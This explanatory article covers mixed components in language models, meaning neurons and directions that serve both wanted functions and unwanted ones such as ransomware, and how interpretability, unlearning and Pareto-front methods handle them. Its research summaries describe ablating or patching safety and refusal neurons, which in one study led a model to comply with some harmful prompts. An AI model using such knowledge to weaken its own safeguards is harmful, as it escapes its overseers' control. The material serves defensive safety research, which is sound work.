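# Deciding what to do with internal components of AI models that serve both wanted and unwanted functions

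## Components, functions and the ways to change them

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, and nobody assigns those numbers to particular abilities, so some internal parts end up contributing both to things people want from the model and to things they want gone. Suppose one neuron, out of several hundred thousand, is active both when the model writes ordinary code for encrypting files and when it writes ransomware, malicious code that encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. An engineer deciding what to do with this neuron could switch it off, but that may weaken both the ransomware and the backup tools that legitimate users ask the model to write.

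The example is hypothetical, but similar decisions come up in pruning (deleting parts of a network), machine unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills) and steering (pushing the model's internal state in some direction while it runs). The engineer first needs to know whether the two functions really share the neuron and how much lost capability is acceptable. The engineer can then choose which parts to change and how, and test the result.

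A *component* is any part of a model that an engineer can change separately: a single weight, a neuron, or a direction in the space of the model's internal states. A *mixed component* is one whose removal measurably affects both the wanted and the unwanted function. Activity alone does not make a component mixed, because a neuron can respond to ransomware without anything later in the network using that response. Removing such a neuron would not change how the model handles ransomware. *Collateral damage* is the loss of performance on wanted functions caused by an intervention aimed at the unwanted one.

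### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the original vector plus everything added so far the *residual stream*. Layers affect one another only through this stream.

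Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, combines information from their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

Feed-forward neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron has a list of input weights $w_{in}$, a bias $b$ and a list of output weights $w_{out}$. Given the current vector $x$, it computes a single number,

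$$a = \sigma(w_{in} \cdot x + b),$$

and adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream. The function $\sigma$ is something simple such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In effect the input weights hold a pattern, $a$ measures how strongly the vector matches that pattern, and the output weights hold the direction that the neuron adds in response.

The number $a$ is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for every token. Editing a weight therefore changes the model for all inputs, whereas an engineer can choose which tokens to edit activations for.

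*Ablation* means switching a component off, usually by setting its value to zero or to its average. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its input weights, bias and output weights to zero. Zero is a reasonable "off" value for most neurons because, they observe, most activations are at or near zero most of the time. Some attention neurons (the individual coordinates of what a head passes on) have a second cluster of values away from zero. For these, using the average may disrupt the model less, since training fitted the later layers to the component's usual value.

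### Several features in one neuron

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "written in French" or "mentions a dog". Real networks often don't have one neuron per feature, which makes the engineer's job harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

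The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis, explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across the neurons and letting the patterns overlap. This works because most features are absent most of the time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present (1) or absent (0), share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each is present independently on one input in a hundred, this happens on one input in ten thousand. If the number represented only one feature, the network would miss the other on one input in a hundred.

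Three features in two neurons are enough to show what sharing does to the engineer's options. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as its illustration. Put text parsing, ransomware and file encryption in their place, with these patterns across the two neurons:

- text parsing: (1, 0)
- ransomware: (−0.5, 0.87)
- file encryption: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pattern, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. When only one feature is present, this returns 1 for that feature and 0 for the other two. The table gives each feature's reading when only that feature is present, after the engineer removes something.

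| Removed | Text parsing | Ransomware | File encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0.25, with an equal false reading for file encryption | 0.25, with an equal false reading for ransomware |
| The ransomware direction | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Neither neuron is a good target. Removing neuron 1 destroys text parsing and leaves most of the ransomware, while removing neuron 2 leaves ransomware and file encryption impossible to tell apart. The last row removes something else, namely whatever part of the two activations lies along the ransomware pattern. Ransomware drops to zero and the two wanted features lose a quarter of their strength. Even that loss is repairable, because the two survivors still point in opposite directions, and a later layer that scaled its readings up by a third would recover both in full. (Real layers hold thousands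 of neurons and several features at once, so nothing comes out this cleanly.)

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a model has enough dimensions to represent its features separately. If one feature is stored along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. But the two directions are perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other untouched. Shi and colleagues reserve the word "superposition" for directions that overlap. The distinction matters to engineers because a mixed neuron does not prove that its functions are inseparable.

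Training can even favour a shared (polysemantic) neuron over a dedicated one, because the shared neuron can give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and which each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average prediction loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

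The trouble a shared neuron causes depends partly on which functions share it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The two kinds of text don't occur together, and the residual stream can already record which one is present, so later layers can determine which feature an active neuron represents. Ordinary and malicious code are much harder to tell apart because they use the same programming languages and libraries, and often call the same functions.

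### Sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors

If neurons are often the wrong unit, an engineer can look for better directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train on a model's activations, after the model itself is finished. It re-expresses an activation vector $x$ as a sum of many possible directions, few of them in use at any one time:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

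Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly *SAE feature* $i$ is active on this input. Training penalises both the gap between the sum and the true $x$ and the total strength of the active features. The second penalty keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Editing only the features cannot change the part of the activations that the sums missed.

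Engineers switch off an SAE feature by subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations while the model runs, because the feature is not a physical part of the model. They can also *clamp* a feature, holding it at a chosen value regardless of the input. One of Templeton and colleagues' features is active on code with security holes, and clamping it to five times its highest observed value led the model to write a program that overran its memory buffer. This feature is the closest real example of something like the ransomware neuron, and a model plausibly also needs it to review code for security holes.

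A *steering vector* is a direction that an engineer adds to a model's activations, or removes from them, at run time. Adding it replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. The direction can come from an SAE, as in some of the interventions in *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), or from subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another.

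### The forget set and the retain set

An engineer can talk about "ransomware" and "ordinary code", but a procedure that selects neurons needs data. The *forget set* is a collection of examples that stands for the unwanted function, and the *retain set* is one that stands for the wanted functions. Pochinkov and Schoots define unlearning in just these terms, as removing ability on "a dataset that exemplifies certain behaviour" or a certain skill. An *importance score*, which estimates how much a component contributes to the model's behaviour, is always a score on some dataset. Retraining methods depend on the two sets as well. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives their general form, in which training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

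$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,[\ell_{forget}(x;\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,[\ell_{retain}(x;\theta)].$$

The first term rewards failure on the forget set $D_f$, and the second penalises damage on the retain set $D_r$. Because the sum has no other terms, these two sets define the functions in practice. If either set is badly chosen, the engineer will be optimising for the wrong functions, even if the solution scores well.

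If all the ransomware samples in the forget set happen to be Windows programs written in C, they fit "ransomware", "code that encrypts files" and "Windows programs in C" equally well. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a partial sample of a behaviour does not uniquely specify it. The paper distinguishes two goals that often share a name. *Untraining* undoes the effect of having trained on the specific examples in the forget set, which suits a person who wants their records deleted. *Unlearning*, in the paper's narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour those examples represent. The engineer wants unlearning, because a model that has lost 300 particular samples can still write ransomware from everything else it learned.

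Forget sets can also include material that the model never knew. *Confess What You Know* (2026) links this to unstable unlearning, because examples on which the model has little confidence can still produce large updates, which damage the abilities it is meant to retain.

The simplest problem with a retain set is that it can contain examples of what the engineer wants to remove. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability while keeping general ability, and used a general text collection called the Pile as the retain set. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they first filtered out text labelled as coming from GitHub, a code-hosting site.

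A retain set that is too different from the forget set causes a less visible problem. If it holds only encyclopaedia articles, a model that loses everything about encryption will look like a success, since it fails at ransomware tasks and still answers history questions. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) criticises the standard unlearning benchmarks for this and pairs the two sets instead. Its 2,583 pairs cover 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity. Each pair matches a harmful use of a concept with a benign use of similar length and structure, which makes it harder for a method to separate the sets by style alone.

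Pairing a forget set with a retain set reveals their overlap but does not remove it. Much earlier work assumed that the two sets share no knowledge. *DUSK* (2025) argues that this is rarely true, because the same information appears in both in different words. Knowing how to call an encryption library, for example, is useful for writing both ransomware and backup software. *DUSK* holds that only knowledge unique to the forget set should be removed.

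The ideal retain set is all the training data outside the forget set, but storage, privacy or access constraints often make this unobtainable. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead combines close neighbours of the forget set with general text. In the ransomware case, the neighbours might be encryption libraries, backup scripts and published analyses of malware.

### The available actions

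With the two functions defined, the engineer can do any of the following with a mixed component.

- Remove it, by ablating it for all inputs. This is cheap and needs no further training, but every function that uses the component loses it.
- Weaken it, by multiplying its activation or its output weights by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor becomes one more thing to choose.
- Steer, by adding or subtracting a direction in the activations. The weights stay as they were, so the engineer can change the strength later or drop the intervention altogether.
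- Intervene only on some inputs, by ablating or steering when a detector flags a request as malicious. Ordinary encryption requests then run through the unmodified model, provided the detector can tell the two apart.
- Retrain it, by adjusting its weights on the forget and retain sets so that it keeps the wanted function and loses the other. The updates can spill over: *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes damage on neighbouring benign tasks to unconstrained updates that alter shared representations.
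- Leave it alone, and either look for other components that carry the ransomware at a lower price or rely on safeguards outside the component, such as a filter on the model's output.

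## Finding out whether two functions share a component

Before choosing among these actions, the engineer has to know which components are mixed. The definition suggests a direct method: ablate each component in turn and re-test both functions every time. But that takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, and a large model can have millions of them, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. So researchers usually start with a cheap estimate and save ablation for whole groups:

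1. Score every component on the forget set, then score it again on the retain set.
2. Take the top-ranked components from each list (say the top 10 per cent) and measure how far the two selections overlap.
3. Ablate the components that appear in both selections, then those that appear in only one, and test both functions each time.

The first two steps only produce candidates, because a component can rank highly on both datasets without being mixed. The reasons for this depend on which score is used.

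### Importance scores

The simplest score is the average size of a component's activation on the dataset. It requires only ordinary runs of the model, but it doesn't measure the effect of the activation. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies the activation by the length of the neuron's output weights, so that a neuron that adds little to the residual stream scores low. This score still doesn't measure whether later layers use what the neuron adds.

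That omission can greatly affect the results. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, grouped the neurons that kept scoring highly together, and tested the groups by ablation. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if the model's prediction changed when they switched off the group, but stayed the same when they kept the group and switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. Groups chosen by activation size explained 2.72 per cent of prompts, and weighting by output length raised this to 2.74 per cent. Both figures were below the 2.91 per cent for a control with shuffled groups. Multiplying each activation by a gradient gave 9.94 per cent.

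A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one number inside the model changes. For a neuron with activation $a$, and a probability $P$ that the model gives to the right answer, the score is a straight-line estimate of what ablation would cost:

$$P(a) - P(0) \approx a\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}.$$

If a neuron's activation $a$ is 2 and $P$ rises by 0.05 per unit of activation, the score is 0.1, so zeroing the neuron should lower $P$ by about ten percentage points. For a single weight $w$ and a prediction loss $L$, the equivalent score is $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$, called SNIP. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

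The straight-line approximation fails when components back each other up. Suppose two neurons each have activation 1, and a later layer computes $\min(1, a_1 + a_2)$. A small change to either activation has no effect, so both neurons score zero. Ablating either one alone also has no effect, but ablating both destroys the function. Shilov and colleagues found a real case in six neurons that make the model follow "an" with a word starting with a vowel. They measured disruption as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. With the other neurons in those layers mostly switched off, removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Other groups have less redundancy. In one that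 copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Repeating the search can reveal backups. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched for safety neurons in repeated rounds, which found 76, then 22, then 7 in the model Qwen2.5-VL. The later ones were backups that the dominant neurons had masked.

The sign of a score matters too, because a neuron can rank highly on a dataset by working against the behaviour in question. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) scores neurons for refusal by making a small change to the prompt, such as swapping two letters in a dangerous keyword, and multiplying the resulting change in each neuron's activation by how strongly its output weights push towards refusal. When the researchers ignored the weights and ranked neurons only by the size of the activation change, ablating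 50 neurons had less effect than ablating 10, because the extra neurons included some that pushed the other way. Ignoring signs can also suggest a trade-off where there is none. A neuron that supports ransomware and hinders backup code would appear in both selections, but removing it would make the model worse at ransomware and better at backup code.

Another family of scores ranks neurons by how much their activations on the same text differ between a model before fine-tuning and the same model after it. These scores suit behaviour that fine-tuning introduced. They miss whatever both models do equally well, so they are little help in studying a skill the model learned in its original training, unless the engineer has an otherwise similar model without that skill. They also assume that each neuron kept its meaning through the fine-tuning.

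Fisher information scores a weight by its average squared gradient:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The gradients are squared because training ends roughly where they average out to zero, so a plain average would make every weight look unimportant. $F_i$ measures sensitivity to a small change in a weight, but deleting the weight sets it to zero, so its size also matters, and $\tfrac{1}{2}F_i w_i^2$ is a better estimate of how far deletion would shift the predictions. The usual form of Fisher information treats weights one at a time, so it misses backups, as the other gradient scores do. It can also be near zero on examples where the model is already certain of its answer.

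None of these scores is best everywhere. With ten neurons ablated in Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues' score reduced the model's leaning towards refusal by 56.2 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the best gradient method. On Llama, the gradient methods did better. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares ablation with a purely statistical ranking of neurons by how well their activations predict a text's category, and the two rankings can differ. Repeating the first step with a second score takes little extra effort, and a component that ranks highly under both is a safer candidate.

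### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the *Jaccard index*, also known as intersection over union (IoU). For two sets of components $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If each set holds 100 neurons and they share 50, the union has 150 members and $J$ is 33 per cent. When $J$ is 50 per cent, sets of equal size share two thirds of their members, so the overlap is larger than it first appears.

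The index should be compared with a chance baseline, which is about 5 per cent for two random selections of 10 per cent of a model's neurons. High-scoring neurons often cluster in a few layers, and this alone raises the overlap, so the random selections should take the same number of neurons from each layer as the real ones do.

### Ablating and patching the groups

Ablating a group of components shows whether a function depends on them. To learn what information their activations carry, an engineer can use *activation patching*, which means recording the activations in one run of the model, copying them into another run, and observing what changes. Liu and colleagues use both methods. They ablate the neurons behind refusal, then copy those neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a benign one to see whether the model refuses. They then restore the original activations on an altered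 prompt and check whether the refusal returns.

Any of these tests can mislead if it measures only surface features of a function. When Liu and colleagues ablated about 50 neurons, the format of the model's response changed on 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only three, each time adding a disclaimer. Those neurons controlled how the model phrased its refusals, while the decision to refuse depended on other components.

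Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, carried out all three steps on reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training. They started from six small language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained reward models for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, using three random seeds for each kind, for a total of 54. They ranked neurons by average activation and kept the top 10 per cent. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections had an index of about 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for random selections matched by layer.

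So the overlap is real, but well over half of it would have appeared by chance. The random control also doesn't account for neurons that are active on almost any text, which a score based on activation size will put in both selections regardless of their function. Scoring a third, unrelated dataset would show how many of these neurons there are.

Tanwar and Atanasova then removed each group from the reward models trained for both goals. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

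| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons matter far more than the others. If the index is 50 per cent, there are about twice as many of them as in either of the other groups, but that difference is too small to explain the gap in importance.

The averages, however, conceal opposing changes on individual tasks. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy on one set of instruction-following comparisons from 94 to 73 per cent and raised it on a set of deliberately deceptive ones from 21 to 36 per cent. Accuracy moved towards 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, on 16 of the 17 tasks from the benchmark RewardBench, as would be expected if the ablation had simply weakened all the models' preferences. The shared neurons may therefore carry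 something as general as the strength of the score, along with anything specific to helpfulness or harmlessness. Removing the harmlessness-only neurons also had opposing effects. It lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on refusing dangerous requests and raised it by 9.7 points on answering safe requests that look alarming, and these changes largely cancel in the average.

To find out what the shared neurons carry, the researchers patched activations from the helpful and the harmless models into the combined one. They scored each task +1 if the two patches moved the result in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, where random neurons averaged 0.375, so the two goals seem to need different activations from these neurons. The evidence is thin, however. The shared neurons scored only −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, and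 a second random control on the harmlessness tasks scored 0.00, which suggests that the measure is noisy.

### Shared neurons with different activation patterns

Larger models give clearer evidence of such a conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ordinary conversations, then trained them further on human preferences for harmless responses. They used a method that only rescales activations, so each neuron kept its meaning. Their importance score is the root-mean-square difference between a neuron's activations before and after the safety training:

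$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{before}(t) - a_i^{after}(t)\right)^2},$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the generated responses. They kept the top 20,000 neurons, between 3 and 6 per cent of the total.

To test whole responses, Chen and colleagues patched activations at every step, because each new token changes what comes next. They ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the chosen activations into the model without safety training, had that model produce one token, added it to the text and repeated the process. Patching the 20,000 neurons recovered over 90 per cent of the trained model's safety, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, also reports that about 5 per cent of neurons are safety neurons.

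Chen and colleagues repeated the search after training for other goals. On Llama-2 and Mistral, the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness correlated strongly with each other and much less with those for reasoning or information extraction. The reward-model study lacks this kind of control, which matters because neurons that are simply very active would rank highly for every goal. About 15,000 neurons were common to safety and helpfulness, and the researchers swapped their activations between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. They used separate scoring models to rate the harm and helpfulness of the responses.

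| Model | Helpfulness activations in the safety-trained model | Safety activations in the helpfulness-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | harm +9.7, helpfulness +9.3 | harm −12.9, helpfulness −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | harm +7.4, helpfulness +7.3 | harm −11.9, helpfulness −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | harm +2.8, helpfulness +2.1 | harm −8.3, helpfulness −2.9 |

Each swap moved the model towards the goal its new activations came from and away from the other. Chen and colleagues use this to explain the *alignment tax*, the loss of helpfulness that tends to come with safety training. They argue that the two goals need different activation patterns from the same neurons, and the model can't have both at once. The result shows that the shared neurons are enough to produce the trade-off, but other neurons may also contribute, since the researchers did not swap the unshared ones for comparison. The result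 is still a reason not to ablate the shared neurons, because setting them to zero produces neither pattern.

### How far the answer depends on the dataset

Both studies identified their neurons using one dataset for each goal. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, asked whether a different dataset would identify the same components. They tested four published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten sets of harmful requests. Each method works with a different unit (single weights, neurons, whole layers, or the small matrices that some fine-tuning methods add). If a safety region is a fixed part of the model, a method should find the same region with all ten sets.

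The regions found with different datasets mostly did not match. Li and colleagues could not get the layer method to identify consistent layers at all. For the other three methods, the Jaccard index across all ten regions was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one case it was 0.01. This is a strict test, since a component counts as a disagreement if it is missing from even one of the ten regions. Still, the source of the data affected the overlap. In one series, nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection. Adding a dataset from that collection last lowered the index by 3.3 per cent, whereas adding the one from outside it last lowered the index by 23.7 per cent.

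Chen and colleagues had reported that their safety neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent between training runs. The two findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues changed the random seed but kept the same data. An engineer who reruns the same search on the same forget set will get a reassuring result, but won't learn whether other forget sets would give the same one.

Li and colleagues also scored ordinary, harmless requests and removed the top-ranked components for those requests from every safety region. The index fell sharply, from 0.62 to 0.16 for the neuron method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It can fall only if the removal takes a larger share of the components common to all ten regions than of the rest. So the "safety" components that the datasets agreed on most were disproportionately ones that ordinary requests also use.

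Safety could still have a particular location despite these results. If several neurons can substitute for one another, as in the group that handles "an", searches with different datasets may find different members of the same group. Li and colleagues compared lists of components and did not test whether ablating the different regions has the same effect on behaviour.

That result gives the engineer a better baseline for the second step. The engineer can build two forget sets for ransomware from separate sources and measure the overlap between them. If the two ransomware sets overlap at only 0.5, then an overlap of 0.5 between ransomware and backup software is not evidence that the two functions differ. The engineer should also run the ablations on examples that were not used in the scoring.

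### Three kinds of sharing

A group of neurons that passes all these tests is mixed, but the tests don't show why, and the reason determines what the engineer can do about it.

Two functions may be unrelated and only share neurons, like the Python code and romance novels in the earlier example. Each then has its own direction in activation space, so a finer unit than the neuron, such as a direction or an SAE feature, can separate them. Removing the unwanted direction also removes a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of the wanted function's strength, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. This loss is zero at 90 degrees and a quarter at 120 degrees, the angle in the ransomware example with two neurons.

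Alternatively, both functions may need the same intermediate step. Shilov and colleagues describe 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, identified by other researchers, that carry out addition both in plain sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Safety also involves shared steps, since, as Li and colleagues note, a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it. A finer unit can isolate such a step more cleanly, but it can't divide the step between the two functions, and removing the step will harm both. The engineer can instead look for another step that only the unwanted function needs.

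The hardest case is a single skill with good and bad uses. A program that encrypts every file in a folder may be identical whether the files belong to the user or to a victim. Examining the components that write the program won't distinguish the two uses, because they differ only in purpose. The model can represent the purpose only if the request reveals it. In that case, the model may represent it in other components, and an intervention could depend on that representation.

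To tell these cases apart, the engineer can repeat the procedure with finer units. If the overlap shrinks and each of the separated groups now affects only one function, the functions were merely packed together. If the overlap persists, the engineer can ablate the parts that only the unwanted function uses. If that disables the unwanted function, the two functions share a step, but the engineer has found a better target. If it doesn't, the functions are most likely one skill with two uses, though undetected backups or units that are still too coarse would give the same result.

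It isn't clear whether the 15,000 shared neurons hold separate patterns for helpfulness and harmlessness, which finer units could separate, or a single pattern running from caution to compliance, which they could not. On Mistral, swapping in the helpfulness activations raised helpfulness by 7.3 points and harm by 7.4, while swapping in the safety activations lowered harm by 11.9 points and helpfulness by only 1.1. The other two models show the same imbalance. This hints at separate patterns, because a single pattern should change helpfulness and harm in about the same ratio in both directions, unless the scores or the rest of the network distort it. A more direct test would be to list how much each kind of training changed each shared neuron's activation, and take the cosine between the two lists. A value near −1 would point to a single pattern, and a value near 0 to separate ones.

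## Setting a limit on lost capability with Pareto fronts

Removing a mixed component also removes some capability. How much depends on the *operating point*, which is the strength of the intervention or the number of components removed. Suppose an engineer tries five settings against ransomware and tests each for the unwanted skill that remains and for ordinary coding ability. A good setting has a low unwanted score and a high capability score. The numbers below are invented.

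| Setting | Unwanted score | Capability | Unwanted score removed | Capability lost | Removed ÷ lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A | 50 | 69 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 66 | 35 | 4 | 8.8 |
| C | 48 | 64 | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |

### Dominance and the front

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. B dominates C because it leaves less of the ransomware skill (45 versus 48) and keeps more capability (66 versus 64). An engineer who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose C.

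No option dominates any of the other five, which include not intervening. Together, these five make up the *Pareto front*. Moving from one of them to another always makes something worse, but the trade-off varies a lot. Going from no intervention to A removes 30 points of the unwanted skill and loses 1 point of capability, while going from D to E removes 10 points of the skill and loses 20 of capability.

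The front covers only the settings that the engineer tested, and an untested one might dominate several of them. (Retraining methods often aim for a weaker condition called Pareto stationarity, which roughly means that no small change to the weights improves both goals at once.)

### Why one operating point isn't enough

If the engineer compares two methods at a single strength each, the result may depend mostly on the strengths chosen. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares two retraining methods for unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set material towards a random vector. KL Min raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better and KL Min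 seemed to have no effect, but at a rate five times higher, KL Min did better by a wide margin. A benchmark that used either learning rate for both methods would have produced a clear but misleading ranking.

The remedy is to run each method at many strengths and compare the resulting curves. For ablation, that could mean removing 10 neurons, then 20, then 50. For retraining, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) varies the weight on the retain-set term of the training objective. Raising the learning rate or the forget weight instead is less useful because it often "breaks" the model.

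Tracing Pareto fronts can take a lot of computing. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods over eight benchmarks, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 chips. They summarise each curve by the area under it, after rescaling both axes. An area of 1 means a method reaches the target level of forgetting with no loss of utility, and 0 means it forgets nothing. Their method, PINT, averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

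The area is useful for comparing methods, but the engineer will use only one point on the curve. One of the eight benchmarks tests whether a method can erase the traces of random noise that researchers had added to some training examples. At the point where the noise became undetectable, PINT kept 91 per cent of the model's utility, while the best alternative kept 63 per cent. The engineer could not have inferred this difference from the gap of 0.05 in average area.

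### The same method can have different fronts

A curve also depends on what the two axes measure. In one of Shkabrii and colleagues' benchmarks, a model has to forget a set of BBC news articles, and they measured forgetting in two ways. When they tested whether the model could still answer questions about the articles, every method removed at least a third of the model's utility before it did as badly as a model that had never seen them. When they tested whether the model could still reproduce the articles word for word, PINT reached that level while keeping 91 per cent of the model's utility. An engineer who set a limit of 10 per cent on lost utility would therefore conclude that the forgetting is feasible only if they used the second test.

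The origin of the unwanted skill matters as well. Many benchmarks first teach a model some invented facts by fine-tuning and then ask a method to remove them. Chew and colleagues point out that this can in principle cost nothing, because going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning removes the new facts and leaves everything else alone. For knowledge from the original training, they prove that, under certain assumptions, some loss is unavoidable. If $\gamma$ is the required drop in the score on the unwanted knowledge, the loss on other knowledge is at least

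$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0,$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. For large $\gamma$ the first term takes over, so doubling the amount of forgetting roughly quadruples the guaranteed minimum loss. The proof doesn't supply values for the constants in a real model, so it can't tell the engineer what to budget. It does give a reason to distrust a front measured on invented facts when the target is something like ransomware, which a model mostly learns in its original training. The experiments point the same way. With identical settings, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the data, while matched knowledge from the original training faded much more slowly.

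### Choosing a point with a weighted sum

The engineer still has to pick one setting from the front. A common approach is to decide how much capability one point of the unwanted score is worth, call that $w$, and choose the setting with the highest value of

$$\text{capability} - w \times \text{unwanted score}.$$

In the example, the engineer should do nothing if $w$ is below about 0.03, choose A if it is between 0.03 and 0.3, D if it is between 0.3 and 2, and E if it is above 2. No value of $w$ leads to B, although B is on the front, because B lies below the straight line from A to D. At B's unwanted score of 45, the line is at a capability of 67.5, and B has only 66. Either A or D therefore scores higher than B for any $w$.

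When one bad answer is enough to do harm, B may be the best choice available, and splitting requests between two models is not a real option. Sending five requests in six to a model with setting A and the rest to one with setting D would give averages of 45 and 67.5, which beats B, but somebody who wants ransomware could resend the request until A answers it.

The result can also be very sensitive to $w$. The engineer chooses A when $w$ is 0.29 and D when it is 0.31. D has 40 per cent of A's unwanted score and 9 points less capability. Few people could say which of those two weights reflects their priorities. Subtracting one score from the other creates the same problem less visibly. Chew and colleagues do this when they rank methods by average retain score minus average forget score. This sets $w$ to 1, and what that weight means depends entirely on how hard the two tests are.

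### Choosing by ratio

Dividing the effect by the side effect avoids having to pick a weight. In the example, A ranks first with a ratio of 30, while D, which removes twice as much of the unwanted skill, has a ratio of 6.

A ratio doesn't reflect the size of the effect. For example, a setting with an unwanted score of 78 and a capability of 69.98 would lower the unwanted score by 2 points and capability by only 0.02. Its ratio would be 100, higher than any in the table, and it would be on the Pareto front, but the model would be almost as good at ransomware as before.

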